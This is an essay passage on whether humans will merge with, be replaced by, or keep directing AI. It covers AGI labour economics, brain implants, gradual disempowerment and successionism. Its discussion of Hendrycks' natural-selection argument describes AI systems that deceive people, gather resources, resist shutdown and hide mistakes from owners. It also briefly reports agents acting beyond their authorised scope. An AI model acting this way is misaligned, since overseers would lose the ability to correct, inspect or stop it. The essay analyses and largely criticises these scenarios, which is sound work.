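In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They argue that workers who went off on their own would have to outbid the AI economy for land, energy and materials. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if these resources are scarce, but expects AGI to increase the supply. Thompson and colleagues also object to his starting point, an economy with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, so showing that workers do better under full automation than under none doesn't show that they would do better than they do now.

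Restrepo's critics doubt that machines can replace work that people value because a person does it, such as sport. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows you perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether you would still insist on seeing a person. Many patients probably wouldn't. Chess supports his critics better, because people still pay to watch Magnus Carlsen even though engines are far stronger and cost almost nothing. But few people can make a living that way.

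Thompson and colleagues also expect the transition to be slow, because computing power may not keep growing as it has. They cited the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best AI score was then 16 per cent, as a sign that machines might need much more computing power to catch up with people, but a model has since passed the average person's score. Their better argument is that machines can surpass people at a job long before replacing them saves money. By one estimate, paying people to do many of the tasks that computer vision can already do would stay cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

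### Are people like horses?

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines could displace human labour as tractors had displaced horses in farming and transport. Horses had a comparative advantage too, because even if engines were better at every job, there was always one where the gap was smallest. But a horse has to eat whether or not its work covers the cost of its feed, and by the 1910s feeding horses and mules took up around a quarter of American cropland. Once a tractor could do the work for less than the cost of keeping a horse, farmers stopped breeding horses, and their numbers collapsed.

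The comparison between people and horses is inexact because people can learn new trades, and much of what the economy produces exists because people want it, whereas it was not produced to benefit horses. The most important difference is that people can own land, and horses could not. Restrepo's workers can always fall back on the old way of producing things, provided they have land to do it on.

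Restrepo's title refers to workers' loss of usefulness rather than their loss of income. If half of all workers stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy they "would not be missed". He suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the income from it. A cook whose wage no longer covers her rent could live well on such a payment, but she would depend on whoever decides how large it is.

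## Over the long run, would people merge with machines, be replaced by them or keep directing them?

Merger looks the least likely of the three, at least if it means using brain implants to keep up with AI. Machines could replace people even if they don't want power, because companies and governments that leave people out of decisions may outdo those that don't. People could keep directing machines if they found ways to resist this competitive pressure, but there is little evidence yet on whether they will.

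### The case for merging

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that during the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect it to remote computers. The artificial part of a person's thinking would grow as computers improved, while the biological part stayed the same size. He expects human intelligence to be a million times greater by 2045. On this account, people choose each step by which they turn into something else, rather than being replaced. Kurzweil relies heavily on the long fall in the price of computing, but that is good evidence only about the remote computers, not about the robots, which nobody has built.

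Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge" that merging with machines is probably people's best chance. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and machines should be on the same team. He thought the merger had already begun, because people follow instructions from their phones and social media feeds determine how they feel. But a person can follow a phone's instructions without merging with it.

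Elon Musk thinks a faster connection to computers would help people keep up with AI, because people take in a great deal through their eyes but send information to computers slowly, through their fingers. He co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to build such a connection. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that this argument assumes a fast brain attached to a slow body.

### What brain implants can do

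Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and software works out which movement the person is trying to make.

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a "pivotal" trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that it will involve people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses them. Permission to run a trial isn't approval of the implant, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink says it has worked with more than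 30 participants, up from 21 in January. Musk had promised "high-volume production" for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*.

Engineers measure connections of this kind in bits per second. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among *N* of them takes log₂ *N*. Someone who hits one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second therefore sends 10 bits a second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's announcements, gives 8 to 10 bits a second as the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Several participants with implants had reached that range by January, and one passed 10 in his first week. In a 2017 Stanford study, three people with earlier implants reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*.

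Implants can also turn attempted speech into text and sound. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute within a week, with errors in 5.8 per cent of words, according to *«Телепатия»* (2026). El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) points out that the result has no scientific or regulatory certification, whereas other research groups publish theirs in peer-reviewed journals. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a slower but more accurate system that let a person with a spinal cord injury type 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of them.

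Any of these speeds can change the life of someone who can't speak or move. But Neuralink's target for speech, according to Génération-NT's *Déjà 21 patients équipés, Neuralink passe à la vitesse supérieure !*, is 140 words a minute, which is only the speed of ordinary conversation. The best implants so far let disabled people control a computer roughly as fast as they could with a mouse, and speak at about half the normal speed. Musk nevertheless predicted in October that within a few years their output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing".

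### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate that almost all human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The same calculation gives about 6 bits a second for the Neuralink participant who reached 75 words a minute, and about 12 for the company's target.

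The senses take in vastly more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that Zheng and Meister calculated their figure for the eye from its 6 million cones, the cells that respond to colour. Each cone sends about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion.

The estimate of 10 bits counts only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing. Zheng and Meister's figure therefore mainly measures how fast people make choices, and Jiang argues that this is why extra electrodes may not help much. More electrodes can make a choice easier to read, but the person still has to make it. An implant could also pick up words that the person was only considering or had decided not to say. The person would then have to spend time confirming which ones they meant.

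Other measurements give different numbers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a rate of 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts English conversation at only 13, because a listener who has followed it can predict much of what comes next. The gap between 10 and 39 matters little here, since machines exchange millions of bits a second.

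Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raise a more serious objection, that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Paradromics, another implant company, puts the coordination of joints at 465 bits a second. If they are right, implants could give people much better control of robotic arms, but that wouldn't help anyone think faster. Jiang also accepts that a faster stream of thought might exist inside the brain, where nobody has measured it.

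Even a modest limit would be a problem for people who hope to keep up with machines by merging with them. Suppose a job takes a person and a machine ten hours, and the person's decisions take up one of those hours. If the machine did the rest instantly, the job would still take one hour, and no further improvement in the machine would shorten it. In general, if the person's share of the original time is *s*, a better machine can make the job at most 1/*s* times as fast. A rival who left the person out would not have this limit. An implant shortens the time it takes to communicate a decision, but not the time needed to reach one.

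### Have people ever merged with their tools?

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people have never merged with their tools and won't merge with AI by default. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants that. A calculator implanted in the head would be little better than a handheld one. A real merger would require rewiring so much of the brain that it would be unclear in what sense it was still the same person's brain.

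The claim that people will never merge with machines is too strong. More than a million people have cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, and many more have pacemakers. But these devices make up for something that doesn't work, and people with good hearing don't ask for cochlear implants. Neuralink's implants are also for people who have lost an ability. Clark would reject the claim for a different reason: he thinks people merged with pen and paper long ago. If he is right, merging requires no surgery, but it also doesn't protect people from being replaced, because a machine can stop being part of someone as soon as it works without them.

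A person can use a brain implant to direct an AI without merging with it. Business Today reports that Neuralink is testing a feature that lets users set an AI agent to work by thinking "Hey Neuralink." That would be very useful to someone who can't type, but the implant only changes how the request reaches the agent, which does the same work for people who type.

Alexander's best argument is that merging will come too late. By his count, people could improve on chess engines' play for only about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and he expects any similar period for AI in general to end before merging becomes possible. Chess may be a poor guide to the length of that period, since people still improve on machines' work in many fields. But Neuralink took more than seven years to implant its first device in a person and has reached only thirty-odd people since, while AI systems have improved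 within months.

### One evolutionary individual

People might merge with machines without implants. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). Their main precedent is the complex cell, which arose when two microbes that had lived separately became so dependent on each other that they came to reproduce as one. Every animal and plant is made of cells descended from them.

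For natural selection to act on a combination of human and AI as a whole, the two would need to do more than depend on each other. According to Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, such combinations would have to differ from one another, some would have to leave more descendants than others, and the descendants would have to be combinations that resembled their parents.

Today's LLMs don't meet these conditions, because they change through company updates and have no offspring. They can still affect human evolution. Rainey and Hochberg point out that AI already influences whom people choose as partners, according to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*. But if a dating app matches a couple, their children don't inherit the app's model of their parents.

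Rainey describes two ways the conditions could hold. AI systems might reproduce by themselves and form lasting partnerships with people, like two species that live together. Or each child might receive an AI system copied from those its parents used, including whatever those systems had learned from the parents. This wouldn't require any change to human genes, only a rule that families or governments reliably followed. An AI system inherited this way would have a much better claim to be part of the human organism than a hammer or a data centre.

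A human generation lasts more than 25 years, while AI companies replace their models within months, so the technology would change beyond recognition when selection among families had barely started. Selection could act faster in Rainey's other example, in which a company's routines and knowledge are stored in an AI system. Someone could copy the system and hire new people to work with it, producing a descendant of the company. Competition would then favour some combinations of company and AI over others, whether or not this benefited the people in them.

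Becoming part of a larger individual also doesn't mean being in charge of it. In Rainey's account of the complex cell, one partner became the nucleus, which regulates the whole, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. He warns that people could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. People would then have both merged with machines and lost power.

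Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. He ranks human–AI partnerships in five levels, from using a tool for one task to sharing memories that both partners can revise and apply to any part of life. The second level, help with organising information, is common, but he considers the top level "not established".

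### Natural selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the same theory to machines alone in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In outline, his argument is this:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what worked before.
3. Systems with some traits will spread more than systems with others.
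4. These three conditions are enough for natural selection, so it will act on AI systems even if they aren't alive.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, such as deceiving people, gathering resources or resisting shutdown, when they help a system spread.
6. The forces that make people and animals cooperate, such as kinship and the need for each other's help, will be weak between AI systems and people.
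7. The most successful systems will therefore put their own spread ahead of human interests, and people will lose control to them.

Like Butler's treatise, this argument relies on competition between owners. A company whose agents must ask permission will be slower than one whose agents don't, so each company has a reason to supervise less, even if they would all prefer that everyone supervise more.

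A small advantage can be enough. Suppose one agent in a hundred cuts corners, and that companies make 20 per cent more copies of such agents each round because they finish sooner. After *n* rounds, the ratio of agents that cut corners to those that don't is

1.2ⁿ / 99

The agents that cut corners are in the majority after 26 rounds, and make up about 99 per cent after 50. But if customers notice the cut corners and buy 20 per cent fewer of these agents, their ratio to other agents shrinks every round instead. We can't tell from the first four steps which of these will happen.

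Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI systems may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare their development to domestication. Farmers made cattle docile by breeding them for thousands of years. Companies can likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market, because customers want it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

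Domestication works only on traits that the breeder can see. A farmer can get rid of a dog that kills sheep only if somebody catches it. If an AI agent hides its mistakes well, its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that makes none, and may even prefer it to an honest agent that reports its mistakes. So the argument depends largely on how well people can inspect what AI systems do. Hendrycks's fifth step is plausible where inspection is poor, but he hasn't shown that inspection will always be poor.

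### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no machine acts selfishly. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. A government that treats its people too badly loses taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do all this work, that restraint disappears.

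People could lose influence over their government if it no longer depended on their taxes. More than 80 per cent of American federal revenue comes from personal income tax and payroll taxes, most of which fall on wages. If most income came from machines instead, a government would depend on the companies that own them and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, many of which have been able to ignore their people because they don't need to tax them.

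If people lost influence in one area, they could also find it harder to keep in another. Companies with few human employees could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and AI systems could write most of what people read, including the news about those laws. Each decision that led there might be sensible. For example, a minister would be doing her job by using the best available adviser, even if that adviser was a program whose mistakes she could no longer recognize.

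States already serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners neither work nor fight, but they do well in most democracies because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive without the economic dependence that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and people still staff Norway's courts and police, so both cases still involve some human participation.

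Another reply is that people will have AI systems on their side too. Koçak and colleagues reconstruct this argument from an interview with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He expects each person to have an AI assistant at least as clever as the systems that try to persuade them, which would block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Such assistants would help against propaganda but less against competition, because an honest assistant might correctly advise a shopkeeper to dismiss her staff before her rivals dismissed theirs.

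Kulveit and colleagues show how people could lose influence without anyone deciding it, but not how likely this is. Their conclusion covers more than unemployment, since people could lose their say over what governments and companies do even if wages held up.

### Can people stay in charge?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as a normal technology, reject the inference that machines will take control as they become more capable. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people work to use those products. The last stage is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to write rules and correct mistakes.

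They also think people can control a machine without watching everything it does. Engineers already limit what a program can access, build in automatic cut-offs, and audit its actions afterwards. Lifts, for example, have brakes that stop them if the cable snaps, even when nobody is watching.

Their case rests partly on a prediction that machines won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments in which AI systems beat elite debaters and professional fundraisers make this prediction look less safe than it did in 2025. They don't refute it, because giving a few pence to charity barely goes against a person's interests.

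The human speed limit of 10 bits a second is less of a problem for directing machines than for merging with them. In a minute, a person can send 600 bits, enough to pick one option out of 2⁶⁰⁰, which is far more options than any real decision involves. A prime minister can approve a budget with one word, but she needs much longer to work out whether she should, and she may have to rely on machines for that as well.

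Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, argued instead in *Resisting Reduction* (2017) that people should try to participate responsibly in networks of people and machines that think together, rather than try to control them. In a later essay, *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, he prefers the term "extended intelligence" for these networks. He describes the idea that AI will make human achievements insignificant as a religion, created mostly by people who have succeeded with computers. Ito's ideal is attractive, but it leaves open what would keep people from losing their influence, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

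In 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted outside the scope that people had authorised. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called in September for slower development in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
- The companies would coordinate how fast they advance.
- Countries would cooperate on the same problem.

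Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. No company can take the other two by itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States would not slow down. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

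OpenAI also paused some of its training during 2026, so companies can stop at least briefly when they are worried. It is less certain that one would stay stopped while a rival overtook it. Slower development would give people more time to learn how to supervise machines, but they would still have to decide who does the supervising. Rules agreed among the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers, which is one reason to want governments involved.

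### How to tell which path we are on

The premises of the argument for supersession support different paths. The premise that machines are natural products supports none of them, because where something comes from doesn't determine its place, as Rainey's mitochondrion illustrates. The premise that people absorb their tools supports merger for as long as the tools still need a user. It also gives some support to replacement, because people find it hard to give up a tool they have absorbed. If machines keep improving until they surpass people in every domain, merging stops being worthwhile for anyone who wants to compete, but people might still direct the machines. Only the premise that whatever does everything better will take over leads directly to replacement, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that premise.

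Present facts won't settle the question, because the two sides mostly agree on them. In the interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is impossible to control permanently, disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the damage will correct itself.

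Merger would become more plausible if healthy people bought implants and then did better than both an AI system alone and people who used the same system with a keyboard. Without the keyboard comparison, the improvement might be due entirely to the AI.

The fate of organisations that stop asking people to approve machines' decisions could show whether machines are replacing people or people are still directing them. If these organisations prosper and their competitors copy them, Hendrycks and Kulveit are probably right about the competitive pressure. If customers leave, insurers charge them more or courts hold them liable, people still have ways to push back. Countries where wages provide a shrinking share of taxes could offer another test, which is whether governments there still change course after losing an election.

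The number of people directing the machines also matters. If a few hundred owners and officials give machines their orders and everyone else lives with the results, most people have lost what influence they had, even though machines haven't taken control.

The most direct test of whether people still direct the machines is to switch the machines off. Many hospitals already practise working without their computers, using paper charts and staff who carry messages by hand. A hospital can still refuse what its AI system recommends if it could run without the system for a week, but not if it would have to close within hours, even if the rules say that a doctor makes every decision.

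## Would it be a loss if machines replaced humanity?

Replacement would be a loss to the people living through it if it took their lives or their say over their own future, however admirable the machines were. Whether it would also leave the world worse off depends on what the machines were like, above all whether they felt anything. Successionists think the right machines could make replacement acceptable or even good, and some call such machines humanity's children.

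### Mind children

*Mind Children*, the 1988 book that also contains Moravec's paradox, made the comparison well known. Moravec wrote that the machines of his day still needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn". He thought they would grow as complex as people within a century, and later into something far greater. He expected this "artificial progeny" to usurp the human race.

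Moravec wrote that people inherit genes from their parents and culture through speech, libraries and computers. In his view, culture still needs living people, but machines do more each year to maintain it. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job". He also regretted that most of what a person has learned dies with them, though their genes survive in their relatives. He therefore saw machines as heirs to a part of humanity that biological inheritance does not preserve.

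Leithauser explains in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his review of the book, that this would make organic and inorganic life the two main divisions of the tree of life. Butler's mechanical kingdom was much the same idea. But a machine could store a culture without enjoying it. It could keep every recipe anyone has written, though recipes matter mainly because somebody likes the food.

### Is it speciesist to prefer people?

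At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring people to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed "pro-human", according to a Business Insider account that Astral Codex Ten quotes.

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" in the 1970s. He argued that an animal's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a person, and that species is no better an excuse than race for ignoring it. If machines can suffer, the same argument applies to them. But Singer's principle gives equal weight to similar interests regardless of intelligence, and he used it to defend chickens. The interests of the people whom machines replaced would therefore count too.

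Musk has since sounded more like Page. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

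Sam Altman had used the same image in his 2017 post on merging. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes his remark that humans will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He thought people would either merge with AI or serve as the bootloader and then fade away. He has more recently said that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, not entities that replace them.

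### Planned succession

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or shared point of view controls the whole world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

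The last step is close to premise 6 of the argument for supersession, so anyone who rejects that premise can reject Sutton's conclusion. His idea of succession also includes succession by technologically augmented people, which is much less alarming than succession by AI alone. And he accepts that something inevitable can still turn out badly.

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he thinks building one would be a great success. He also sees succession as a stage in the history of the universe, which produced stars, then planets, then life, and is now producing designed beings. He argues that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas the designers of a mind can understand it and change it deliberately. Today's LLMs don't fit this description well, because developers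 train them without knowing in detail how the models work. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton recommends meeting the transition to designed beings with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton told Patel that he is open to change partly because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have had good reasons to want change but should still have asked what kind of change before joining a revolution.

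The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports another of Sutton's arguments, that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. That may be a reason not to enslave them, or not to build them, but it doesn't justify letting them rule us, because a being can be free without ruling others.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces part of WIRED's account of a symposium he held on the idea.

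Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes another event, which Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. He told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame that humanity carries, and asked whether people should hand it on if AI could carry it further. Over drinks, a researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that it would be all right if no people survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing.

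Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Vox calls the view highly influential. Attendance is weak evidence of influence, since people can attend without agreeing. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to say he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Some people who want humanity to give way to something else are not successionists in this sense. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many of them reject replacement by separate machines and want successors who are extensions of themselves, for example through uploading. Other people expect humanity to lose control but don't want it to. Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI company in *Handing over humanity* who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He doesn't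 prefer this outcome, but he thinks it is better than everyone dying.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of the view's appeal. People who build AI want to believe they are doing good, yet many think it might destroy humanity. Successionism removes the conflict by treating humanity's replacement as a good result. This may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People who reject it also have a psychological motive, since they want to think well of their own species.

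### Would the machines be our children?

The argument from offspring has three steps:

1. The machines that might replace humanity would be its offspring.
2. People rightly accept that their offspring will succeed them.
3. So people should accept that machines will succeed them.

Fuller (2015), in *Doing Justice To Machines In An "Organicist" World*, gives the boldest defence of step 1. He says the only real difference between a child and a machine is "a womb versus a factory", and expects even that to fade as people learn to design babies and grow them outside the body. He therefore likens refusing machines any respect to disowning one's children, and blames it on an "organicist" prejudice. He points out that mental arithmetic was seen as a sign of genius until calculators could do the same sums. People then saw it as a party trick, but thought no better of the calculator.

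Fuller is right that it shouldn't matter where someone was made. A girl grown in an artificial womb would have the same rights as her classmates. But she would be able to feel pain, and nobody knows whether a machine can. Fuller expects people who remember the struggles for racial and sexual equality to side with "insubordinate machines". But those struggles were about equal standing, and women won the vote without taking it away from men.

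Step 2 is true of most families, but parents accept being succeeded by their children for particular reasons, which may not apply to machines. One reason is that they brought the children up. Developers do something similar when they train a model on human writing and then reward the behaviour they want, but a company also shapes its product to sell. The forum post *Why I am not a successionist* compares AI to llamas that chimpanzees raised for meat. The llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. Unlike humans, who evolved from apes, the llamas weren't descended from the animals they replaced.

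Sutton says people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring. Adoption partly supports him, since adoptive parents and their children need not be related. But adoptive parents choose a child for the child's own sake and then live with the child for years, which is not true of the llamas or of an AI product.

Parents also hope to pass on some of their values. Patel notes that people teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, though he doesn't think any values are universally accepted. Parents can teach these values without planning their children's careers. Sutton replies that children always develop values that seem strange to their parents. They do, but parents' tolerance has limits. A father may accept his daughter's new religion and still object if she burns down the neighbours' house. Patel adds that being human isn't enough to make a successor acceptable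 either, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily leave the future to them.

According to Vox, successionists think it is wrong even to align AI with human values, because AI could become morally better than people. Anyone who holds this view can no longer rely on much of the comparison between AI and children, because good parents teach a child right from wrong even though the child might one day be wiser than they are.

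Consent is a harder problem. A couple can decide to have a baby, and a shopkeeper can leave the shop to her son, but nobody has the authority to give away everyone else's future. Sutton himself wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If he means that everyone has to agree, a single refusal would prevent succession. He also says that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, but that is a reason for them to want more influence rather than give up what they have.

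A Forethought article argues for handing difficult decisions to AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics, because they would be less likely than people to make terrible moral mistakes. It answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that the default path would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. If the machines' judgement were that good, people would have a strong reason to listen to it, but they could still keep the right to refuse.

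The comparison is weakest on harm to the parents. Children usually succeed their parents because the parents grow old, and the children often look after them. A son who poisons his mother for her house is still her offspring, but that doesn't excuse him. Ordinary succession also leaves everyone else free to have children and grandchildren of their own. People accept that their children will outlive them, but step 3 requires them to accept much more.

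### What might not survive

Scott Alexander thinks whether it would be a loss for machines to replace humanity depends on what the machines are like. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, he imagines robots that settle the galaxy, remember people fondly, argue about politics and build monuments. He also imagines an unconscious machine that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to fall between the two, and lists three things that might be lost.

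He thinks consciousness matters most, because losing it forever might be a total loss. If all complex information processing is conscious, any machine able to outcompete people will be conscious too, but if only a few kinds are, the machines that replace people may feel nothing.

Faggella agrees that consciousness matters, so he wants successors that have it. The subtitle of *Martin Rees*, an episode of his podcast, gives the British cosmologist's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But consciousness can't be enough by itself, because mice are probably conscious and nobody thinks people should step aside for them.

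A successionist could reply that the possible benefit is worth the risk. Suppose conscious successors would create *m* times as much value as people would, that unconscious ones would create none, and that the chance of consciousness is *p*. On average, succession then comes out ahead if

*p* × *m* > 1

If *m* is a million, a chance of one in a thousand is easily enough. But *m* is an invented number, and the same arithmetic favours waiting. If the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly, spending a century studying consciousness first would lose one ten-millionth of that value. If that century raised *p* from one in a thousand to one in two, the expected value would be 500 times as high. The gamble isn't a good one just because competition between companies might make waiting difficult.

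Alexander would also accept successors more readily if they were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of one model might be more like a hive mind than a nation. This matters because friendship and generosity require at least two individuals. A successionist might answer that a single contented mind wouldn't miss friendship or generosity, but someone who has never had a friend wouldn't miss friendship either, and still lacks something good.

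The last items on his list are art and curiosity. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to study physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a machine built solely for one purpose might have no use for it. Successionists can point out that people might not recognise the art of a greater mind, just as a caveman would be baffled by James Joyce's *Ulysses*, but failing to understand something is no evidence that it is art.

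Alexander and Faggella would both judge a successor by its qualities, so they disagree less than one might expect. Alexander stresses that the kind he could accept won't appear by default, and that making it would take the same work as making one whose judgement about humanity's fate people could trust.

### Attachment to one's own kind

Some people would object even to a successor that met all these conditions. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Successionists tend to take a wider view. Sutton adopts "the point of view of the universe", and Faggella thinks it would be silly to tie morality to human chromosomes. But the universe has no preferences. Machines might have some, and Samuel's argument would then give them a reason to value themselves, but it wouldn't give people a reason to make way for them.

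In his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined fair-minded, benevolent aliens who studied people and concluded that it would be better to remove them. He thought the question left for us would be which side we were on. Siding with humanity needn't mean believing that humans are superior, just as a Welsh speaker can want her language to survive without thinking it better than English.

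A successionist may object that racists also appeal to attachment to their own kind. Alexander answers that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Attachment can justify wanting to survive, but not cruelty to others, including machines if they can suffer.

It is less clear how far into the future this attachment should reach. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV calls on people to "remain profoundly human". Samuel thinks that isn't enough guidance, because humans have never stopped changing; farming, for example, altered the human jaw. According to the forum post about the llamas, a slower future with humanity's actual descendants is preferable to one in which AI produces more total well-being, but a worthy AI successor would be worth building if extinction were nearly certain.

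### The people alive now

Alexander asks readers to imagine an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far ahead of ours. If people could stop them with a computer virus, he thinks even Larry Page would want to use it. Killing people violates their rights, whatever the killers go on to achieve. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't come by force.

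Sutton's condition that change be voluntary answers this objection in principle. The AI researcher at the New York symposium did not answer it when he said he was "okay" with human extinction "on the cosmic level". A large benefit to future machines wouldn't compensate anyone who had died for it.

Suppose instead that nobody dies early, but everyone freely decides not to have children and leaves the planet to machines. No one's rights are violated, yet the last generation could still lose something. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers a world in which people have become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. He argues that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to them if they knew nobody would live after them. A successionist could reply that machines might carry on some human projects,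 such as mathematics, but machines would have no use for a cure for cancer.

### Neither continuity nor difference settles it

Even if machines belong to one series with people and their tools, they wouldn't necessarily keep what people value. Some cave fish descend from fish that could see, but lost their sight gradually over generations. A line of machines could likewise begin with human culture and end with nobody who cares about it. A successor isn't good just because it continues a series that includes humanity, or because it can be called natural.

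A difference in kind doesn't make a successor worthless either. If an asteroid killed everyone on Earth tomorrow, it would still be good that people on a distant planet were falling in love and writing songs, even if they shared no ancestor or chemistry with us. But it matters what the difference is. If Seth is right that only living things are conscious, a galaxy of computers might contain no one whose life could go well. If the only difference is that machines lack the standing people give each other, as Fenoglio argues, they might still be able to enjoy their lives. That would make them better successors than unconscious machines, but it wouldn't entitle them to replace people.
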